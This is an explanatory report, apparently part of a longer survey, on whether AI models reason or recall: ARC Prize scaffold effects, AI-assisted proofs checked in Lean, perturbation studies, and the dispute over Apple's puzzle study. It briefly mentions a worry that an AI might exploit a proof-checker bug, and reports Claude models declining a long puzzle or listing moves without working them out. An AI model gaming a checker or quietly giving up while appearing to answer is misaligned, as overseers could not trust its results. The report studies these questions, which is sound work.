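Whether it did so depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two setups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's model, the only thing the model can carry forward through a game is the set of notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses the company's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

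| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's parameters are the same in both columns. The adapted setup lets the model keep what it has already worked out, but doesn't tell it anything about the games or search for moves on its behalf. The low scores in the standard setup are therefore weak evidence that the model can't discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. They suggest that it often fails to write down what it will need later, as a person might if they had to play a long game from notes and forgot everything else between moves. Writing good notes is also part of solving a problem, so the standard score measures a real but different ability.

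The choice of setup can even change which model scores higher. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected. In ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't label the setup, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%.

ARC Prize also compared the number of actions the model took with a human baseline. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. A system that tried moves at random until something worked would need far more, so the action count is better evidence than the completion score that the model worked out the rules. In the standard setup, the model's notes used its own shorthand for the positions of objects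 and the order of planned moves. ARC Prize doesn't call the result general intelligence, and the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most situations in life lack.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even on hidden tasks, a model can give the right answer for a reason the designer didn't intend. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the highest object". If the highest object in every example is also blue, "keep the blue object" will work just as well. A model that receives the grids as text sees each colour as a digit, so it could use a rule about which digit is larger.

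Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute looked for such shortcuts in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. They asked o3 and other models of the time for the output grid and the rule behind it in words, and graded the two separately. When the models received the puzzles as text, the best were about as accurate as people, but their rules often relied on surface features of the grids and captured the intended concept much less often than people's rules did. When the models received images, their accuracy dropped sharply, but many of their rules were still right even though they failed to apply them.

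Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the models' ability on text and understated it on images. The design is weak in that it relies on self-report. The rule a model writes down may not be the one it used to produce its grid, and the same is true of people. A stronger test would give the model a new grid in which the highest object is red and a lower one is blue, and check which object it keeps. The study also tested models from 2025. Quanta Magazine, which discusses the study, reports that all the researchers it interviewed accepted that such failures may not apply to the newest systems.

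### Proofs of open problems

Nobody has the answer to an unsolved research problem, whereas somebody already has the answers to a private test. If no proof existed when the model was trained, the training data can't have contained one, so the model can't have recalled it. This is about as secure as an argument against contamination can be, though it only rules out recall of a complete proof. How strongly the result supports reasoning depends on how much of the work the model did and how it did it.

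In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. According to Quanta Magazine, the system was a general-purpose reasoning model and needed only one attempt. If Bubeck is right that it also worked without an outside checker, the scaffold contributed less to this result than to any other famous one.

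The second case concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the result. They had reason to claim more credit, which makes their account more believable. But a randomized method of the same speed had existed since the 1990s, so the model was working in an area where people had already come close.

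People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises the four-page note that Alpöge published with the code. The argument builds on Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a related statement in a simpler setting. One ingredient of that method has no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of how to imitate it. He also writes that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the proof, and that a version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. He therefore probably didn't supply the details, but he may well have directed the work by choosing which approaches to pursue and when to drop them. His note gives a timeline of about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked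 in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the account of who contributed what comes from an interested party.

An Anthropic employee had already asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem in the summer. It failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the points the hypothesis is about lie where it predicts. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research.

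The proof's correctness is much better documented than its origin. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step against fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined beforehand. They then ran the proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner, who wrote one of those checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a bug in one program is unlikely to be in the others too. Some people had worried that an AI might exploit a bug in the kernel rather than find a proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI system do this unless someone had asked it to.

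A Lean check certifies only the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about another AI result, on the equations of fluid flow, whose Lean proof doesn't match the written proof published with it. The theorem can then be true even if the written reasoning is wrong. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because Alpöge chose not to publish the prose version.

### What a new proof leaves open

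A model could produce a new proof by combining methods it remembers until a checker accepts the result, as the retrieval hypothesis holds. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, observed that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But the hard part is finding which results fit together, and the Riemann proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones) that all have to fit. If combining known methods in this way counts as retrieval, then most of what human mathematicians do is also retrieval.

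Some results also look less like combination than others. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results at once. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many practical problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her first impression that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it. An expert's surprise is decent evidence that the construction wasn't in the literature, at least not in a form that experts knew. The poor writing is a reason not to judge a model's reasoning by its explanations, whether they are clear or unclear.

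Then there is the number of attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of finding a proof on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, the chance of at least one correct proof is about 95%. A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 can still look very capable when a checker can pick out the correct proof. The successful attempt would still count as reasoning, since chance alone doesn't produce a long valid proof, but nobody should expect the model to reason as well on its next attempt.

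The same issue arises when developers test a system on many problems and publish only the successes. Reporting every problem tried is better because it gives readers a success rate. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to propose solutions, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results within a few months, which gives readers a sense of the difficulty.

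Selection is a weaker objection for the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI. He argues that with earlier results one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named this problem in advance as the great test. Experts also didn't expect a proof soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

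Together, these results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. They also give some evidence about how the solutions are produced, because a long valid argument has to come from something that keeps its parts consistent. The share of that work done by the network, rather than by the checker or the mathematician, varies from case to case.

### Work that no program can check

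Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The research group Epoch AI has tested something close to this on its own office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for those tests. They chose jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the background and use tools, as an employee would, and people grade the result as they would a colleague's. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

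Epoch repeated the test in November with six recent models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor in analysing a data centre.

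A model can average 82% and still never meet the standard. The average gives credit for each part of a job done well, but an employer needs the whole job done well enough to use. A research plan with excellent formatting and a useless central question could earn most of the points. The standard is also Epoch's own, and other organisations might accept work that Epoch would send back.

The tasks were no more likely than an open problem to have answers in the training data, yet the results were far worse, probably partly because no program can check a research plan. A mathematician can discard any number of bad proofs because Lean can check each one, but a model has to judge its own drafts of a plan. Hong found that the models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so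 more attempts would help little if the models had to choose among them.

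## Changing familiar problems to separate recall from reasoning

Testers can also change a problem that a model already solves and compare the scores. Some changes, such as new names and numbers, should make no difference. A model that can work out how many apples Maria has left after giving 3 of her 8 to Tom should also manage when Ahmed gives Lucy 4 of his 9 pears. Other changes, such as a new rule, should change the answer. In ordinary numbers 45 + 36 is 81, but in base 9, which groups numbers by nines instead of tens, it is 82. A model that only remembers the usual answer will write 81 in both cases.

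These tests mainly detect recall of a particular problem, which is different from remembering a general method such as adding in columns. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing earlier text almost exactly, and warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation.

### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), is the best-known test of this kind. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. A program then filled in the blanks to produce 50 versions of the test. Of the 25 models they tried, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

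Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by over 65% on such questions, and o1-preview also did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

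Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked whether chance or harder arithmetic could explain the drop from new names and numbers. They reran that part of the test on 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each model's answers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_V V + \beta_\gamma \gamma + u_q$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ lets each question have its own difficulty. The term $\gamma$ measures how large the numbers in the question are by summing their base-10 logarithms. If $\beta_V$ is clearly below zero, the model does worse on new versions for some reason other than the size of the numbers.

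Even without $\gamma$ in the equation, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought they'd avoided. With $\gamma$ included, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. When the models wrote short programs to do the arithmetic, the size of the numbers stopped mattering. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training.

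This weakens the original conclusion without refuting it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Chance could also explain why 21 of the 25 models shifted in the same direction, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, most models would do better on them.

Later models handle these changes much better. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models on the new versions, and their scores fell by an average of 1.4 points with chain of thought and 4.3 without it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 problems in seven ways, at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the problems contained distracting text, and the stronger models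 mostly handled rewording and new formats.

Training on similar problems may explain part of this improvement. The templates have been public since 2024, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* notes that developers commonly train models on altered problems to make them more consistent. Such training is a less likely explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's steady results on the disguised planning tasks described earlier, because Corrêa and colleagues wrote those tasks themselves.

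The survey lists many other changes that preserve a problem's logic, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or renaming the variables in a program. It classes the resulting failures as robustness problems, meaning that a model's performance looks adequate but is unstable. The survey doesn't try to settle whether models reason. Such failures are relevant mainly to the reliable-procedure definition of reasoning.

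### New rules and riddles without a trick

A model can handle new names and numbers by recalling a method, but that method gives the wrong answer if the rule changes. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used this idea to build "counterfactual" tasks, which were unfamiliar versions of tasks in areas such as coding and chess. GPT-4 and other models of the time could do some of them, but did much worse than on the ordinary versions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found the same problem in small models trained by reinforcement learning. When problems introduced a rule that contradicted common knowledge, one model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and its written reasoning relied on prior knowledge.

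A low score on an altered problem could also mean that the model can't do the new problem. Malek, Ge and colleagues included a control for this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). They took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. In the altered version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

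For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same easy logic in a different setting. In one of these, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. If a model solves the football version but not the chameleon one, it can do the logic, but the resemblance to the famous puzzle misleads it.

| Model | Original puzzle | Made trivial | Made trivial, new setting |
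|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested this way did better in the new setting. The gap for o3 is only about three puzzles, so the fact that all nine differ in the same direction is better evidence than any single figure. Grading only the final answers can also hide recall. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle without finding the simpler solution, which is to pair off the purple and yellow chameleons.

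*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 30 riddles and also tested people. One riddle describes a cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six each.

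| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models had looked for a trick in about nine out of ten of their wrong answers to the altered riddles. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that recall caused some of the errors, because it's hard to see why else knowing the original would make the altered version harder. But recall doesn't always lead to errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, and only Claude did badly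 on the altered ones.

The models ran with extended reasoning switched off and were prompted for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the test measured something close to a first response. Some of the altered riddles are also odd. For one about what has keys and can open locks, the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone else with keys. A reader could reasonably expect "What am I?" to have a cleverer answer.

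Another weakness of the human comparison is that the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the rest had no old answer to recall. A fairer comparison would include people who know the cowboy riddle by heart, since they might also say that the horse is called Sunday before noticing the Monday.

### Removing the right answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, changed multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. This change works for almost any subject, and it prevents a model from succeeding by matching the question to a familiar answer. They tested 16 models on MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, and on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%.

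These are relative falls, so a drop from 89% to 65% counts as 27%. An earlier version of the study, *None of the Others* (2025), gives scores for each model. These are for MMLU in English:

| Model | Ordinary questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

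Scores generally fell less for models trained for reasoning, and a model's size was a poor predictor of how much its score would fall. Most models' scores also fell less on the private questions, which suggests that contamination had raised some of the MMLU scores.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, but random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. A response bias is a tendency to choose or avoid a particular option regardless of the question. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is usually wrong in ordinary tests, and they take scores below chance as a sign of almost pure memorisation. But a model could know the subject well and still avoid that option. Testers could check for this bias by also replacing a wrong option with "none of the others" and seeing how often the model picks it.

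The altered questions are also harder for anyone. Suppose a student can reject any single wrong option with a probability of 0.9. The probability of rejecting all three, if the judgements are independent, is

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

The same student might recognise the correct option 95% of the time when it's listed. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how far people's scores would fall.

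*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) found this difficulty in a model called Jev, even on newly written problems. Jev got every time calculation right when the correct option was present, but did worse when it had to reject all the options. On 20 problems that required dividing and rounding up, its score fell from 18 to 2. It made no mistakes on scheduling problems either way. When the researchers gave Jev the result of a calculation, it could mostly reject the wrong options again. A large drop in score when "None of the other answers" is correct can therefore come from trouble rejecting options, even if the model has never seen the question.

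### What a human control group adds

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model scores 90% on some familiar problems and 75% on altered versions of them. People score 85% and 78%. The model's drop exceeds theirs by

$$(90 - 75) - (85 - 78) = 8 \text{ points}$$

The 7-point drop in people's scores is an estimate of how much harder or more confusing the altered problems are. If this difficulty affects people and models equally, only the other 8 points of the model's drop need an explanation specific to the model.

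Those 8 points might still be chance. If each of the four percentages comes from $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.78 \times 0.22}{n}}$$

With 200 answers for each percentage, the standard error is about 5.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 18.5. The testers could be confident that the model got worse, but not that it got worse by more than people did. With 1,000 answers each, the interval would be about 3.3 to 12.7. Asking the model the same 20 questions 50 times would not give the same precision, because those answers aren't independent.

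If the 8 points hold up in a larger test, the testers still have to find the cause:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the original problems | Keep the altered logic but change the setting and wording | The model's score recovers |
| The altered problems are harder, especially for models | Write unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty, or supply a calculator | The model does equally badly on the unfamiliar problems, or recovers with the calculator |
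| The wording is ambiguous | Have careful readers explain each problem, and rewrite those they disagree about | The gap closes on the rewritten problems |
| The model avoids a particular option | Include the same option in questions where it is wrong | The model rarely picks it there either |
| Chance | Repeat the test with many new problems | The gap shrinks towards zero |

A human group can't replace these controls. Larger numbers, for example, may make a problem harder for a model but make little difference to someone with a calculator. The people also need conditions similar to the model's, including the same chance to work the problem out and similar familiarity with the originals.

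### People depart from abstract rules too

The main reply to all these studies is that people also make mistakes when irrelevant details change. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. In one question, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the possible answers are that the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table instead, so it should get colder. Both people and models did well on the first question and badly on the second.

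People averaged 71%. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, averaged 61% but tended to do worse on the same kinds of question as people did. Its scores across 22 groups of questions correlated with theirs at 0.89. For example, if something is north of Ali and Ali turns around, it's still north of Ali. People got this right 64% of the time when the thing was a distant city and 58% when it was a nearby object such as a painting. Gemma also did worse with nearby objects.

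Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. When a second group of people later retried the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes and defend them in writing.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. They studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. Some heads responded more to the objects in a question, such as a painting or a mountain, and others more to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. The researchers then switched heads off to see how the answers changed, a method called causal intervention. Switching off the heads that responded to objects made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off the ones that responded to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. They conclude that models give human-like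 answers because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning. The experiment is direct evidence only about the models, since it included no similar intervention on people.

The study undermines one argument that models don't reason, but it does not show that they do. If sensitivity to irrelevant details ruled out reasoning, much of what people do wouldn't count as reasoning either, a conclusion Studdiford and Lupyan reject. A critic could reply that people can step back, notice the mistake about the painting and correct it. The researchers accept this, but testing whether models can do it equally well would mean giving both groups the same chance to reconsider.

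It's also possible that people often don't reason by abstract rules, at least when they answer quickly. That fits their errors here, although someone who can apply a rule may not bother to use it for a question about soup.

Some of the questions, however, may be flawed. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. If people had been guessing, about half would have been right. Almost all of them probably assumed that the story mentioned the stove because Ali was going to heat the stew. Asking them again wouldn't reveal this, because they would read the story the same way. Adding "The stew stays on the table" would be a better check, because if nearly everyone then answered correctly, the problem was the wording.

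Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the coffee and stew questions differ by only one noun. People used what they know about coffee and stew to decide what was happening. That is often a sensible way to understand a story, but they weren't applying a rule that ignores content.

The comparison with people is also weaker for stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, well above the human average, and their errors were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine these models' internals, so they couldn't tell whether the models used more abstract rules or better patterns.

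## Raising the difficulty and the dispute over Apple's puzzle study

Testers can also make a puzzle bigger while keeping its rules the same. Anyone who has mastered long division on four-digit numbers can do it on twelve-digit numbers, although it takes longer and there are more chances to make a mistake. If a model's accuracy falls as a puzzle grows, the model may have no general method, or it may have one and make mistakes carrying it out.

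The best-known study of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called it "pretty devastating" to language models, but Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". Much of the disagreement is over details of how the puzzles worked and what the models wrote.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because they could set the difficulty precisely. They distrusted math contest questions partly because models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggested that the older questions had leaked into the training data. Puzzles generated by a program largely avoid that problem, and a simulator can check every move.

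| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
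| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks into a required stack | Grows roughly in step with $n$ |

The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The researchers compared models in matched pairs, with and without long reasoning traces. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched on and off, and the other was DeepSeek-R1 and the standard model DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose traces they couldn't see. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and no model had tools. An attempt failed if it included a single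 illegal move, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

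The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the traces became shorter, although most of the 64,000 tokens were still available. Shojaee and colleagues then put a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

The mistakes also came in odd places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". Quanta Magazine mentions that Linzen's laboratory published similar results.

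### A rebuttal that began as a joke

Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came from the design of the test. Some of the river crossings were impossible, and the Tower of Hanoi required more output than the models could produce. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported "very high accuracy" in a small number of trials.

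Many people shared the paper as a serious refutation, but Lawsen later admitted it was "intended as obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. Marcus called the paper an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

Lawsen's most important error was to assume that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop a model at six or seven disks, very close to where the real models failed. But the models write the list only once. After readers pointed this out, Lawsen corrected the estimate to 12 or 13 disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) still repeated a version of the faulty estimate in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*.

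Chan (2025) reran part of Apple's test and then made the better objections in earnest in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, so nobody needs to rely on Lawsen for them.

### The impossible crossings

The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross without breaking the rules. The first version of the study included larger groups with the same boat, so a model that correctly answered that there was no solution would have scored zero.

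In the revised version, from November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues use at most five pairs. They replied to critics that six or more pairs need a bigger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They also point out that most of the failures begin at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. So the impossible cases were a serious mistake in the test, but the models Apple tested still collapse when those cases are removed.

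Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only solvable river crossings, with ten attempts at each. It did better than the models Apple tested, reliably taking 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, which can take at most three pairs across, so the early failures may have been specific to the models Apple chose.

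The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a puzzle's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, without separating any actor from their agent. This takes $2 \times 100 - 3 = 197$ crossings, but the model has to discover only one short routine. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of crossings work.

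### Running out of space or giving up

At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens allow roughly 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which take 8,191. The revised study leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. The final list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain why models failed at that size.

A model may still stop trying before it reaches the limit. Chan found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the ten-disk puzzle by hand. This would explain the shorter traces, and Chan considers it good judgement rather than a limit on reasoning.

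Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first mistake comes far too early for a lack of space to be the cause. With eight disks, it typically comes around move 40 or 50 out of 255. This is a good answer to the claim that models ran out of space, but not to Chan's explanation, because a model that lists moves without working them out will also go wrong early.

A better check is to ask for fewer moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only the next few moves, then sent a new request that started from the resulting position. The model still failed at about eight disks. Beyond that size it also used fewer tokens per request, even though no request called for a long answer. This is fairly strong evidence that output length wasn't the whole problem. But dividing the task also makes it harder in one way, because the model has to work out where it is in a half-finished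 puzzle each time instead of continuing a pattern.

Su and colleagues instead removed the need to remember where the disks were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time through software that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position. They failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and tended to return to an earlier position and repeat the same moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact point of failure is uncertain, but their results don't support the idea that losing track of the disks caused the collapse.

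### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, regardless of what came before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of making $t$ correct moves in a row is $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of moves $H_s$ at which its success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

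| Accuracy per move | Success with 8 disks | Success with 10 disks | Moves at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | about 6,930 |

On a test of single moves, models with 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy would look almost identical, but on the ten-disk puzzle the first would usually fail and the second would usually succeed. A model can therefore score low on a long puzzle even if it understands each step very well.

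But this simple calculation doesn't fit Apple's results. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so if errors were independent, adding a disk would roughly square the success rate. A model that solved 80% of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64% with eight disks, and one that solved 60% should solve about 36%. Marcus reads Apple's graph as showing that Claude solved somewhat less than 80% with seven disks and almost none with eight.

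The position of the first mistake leads to the same conclusion. If half of the eight-disk attempts had gone wrong by move 50, a constant error rate would leave a quarter of them correct at move 100. But models solved more than half of the smaller puzzles that took about 100 moves, so they must have been making more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle from early on, as Chan's explanation predicts.

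### Errors that depend on one another

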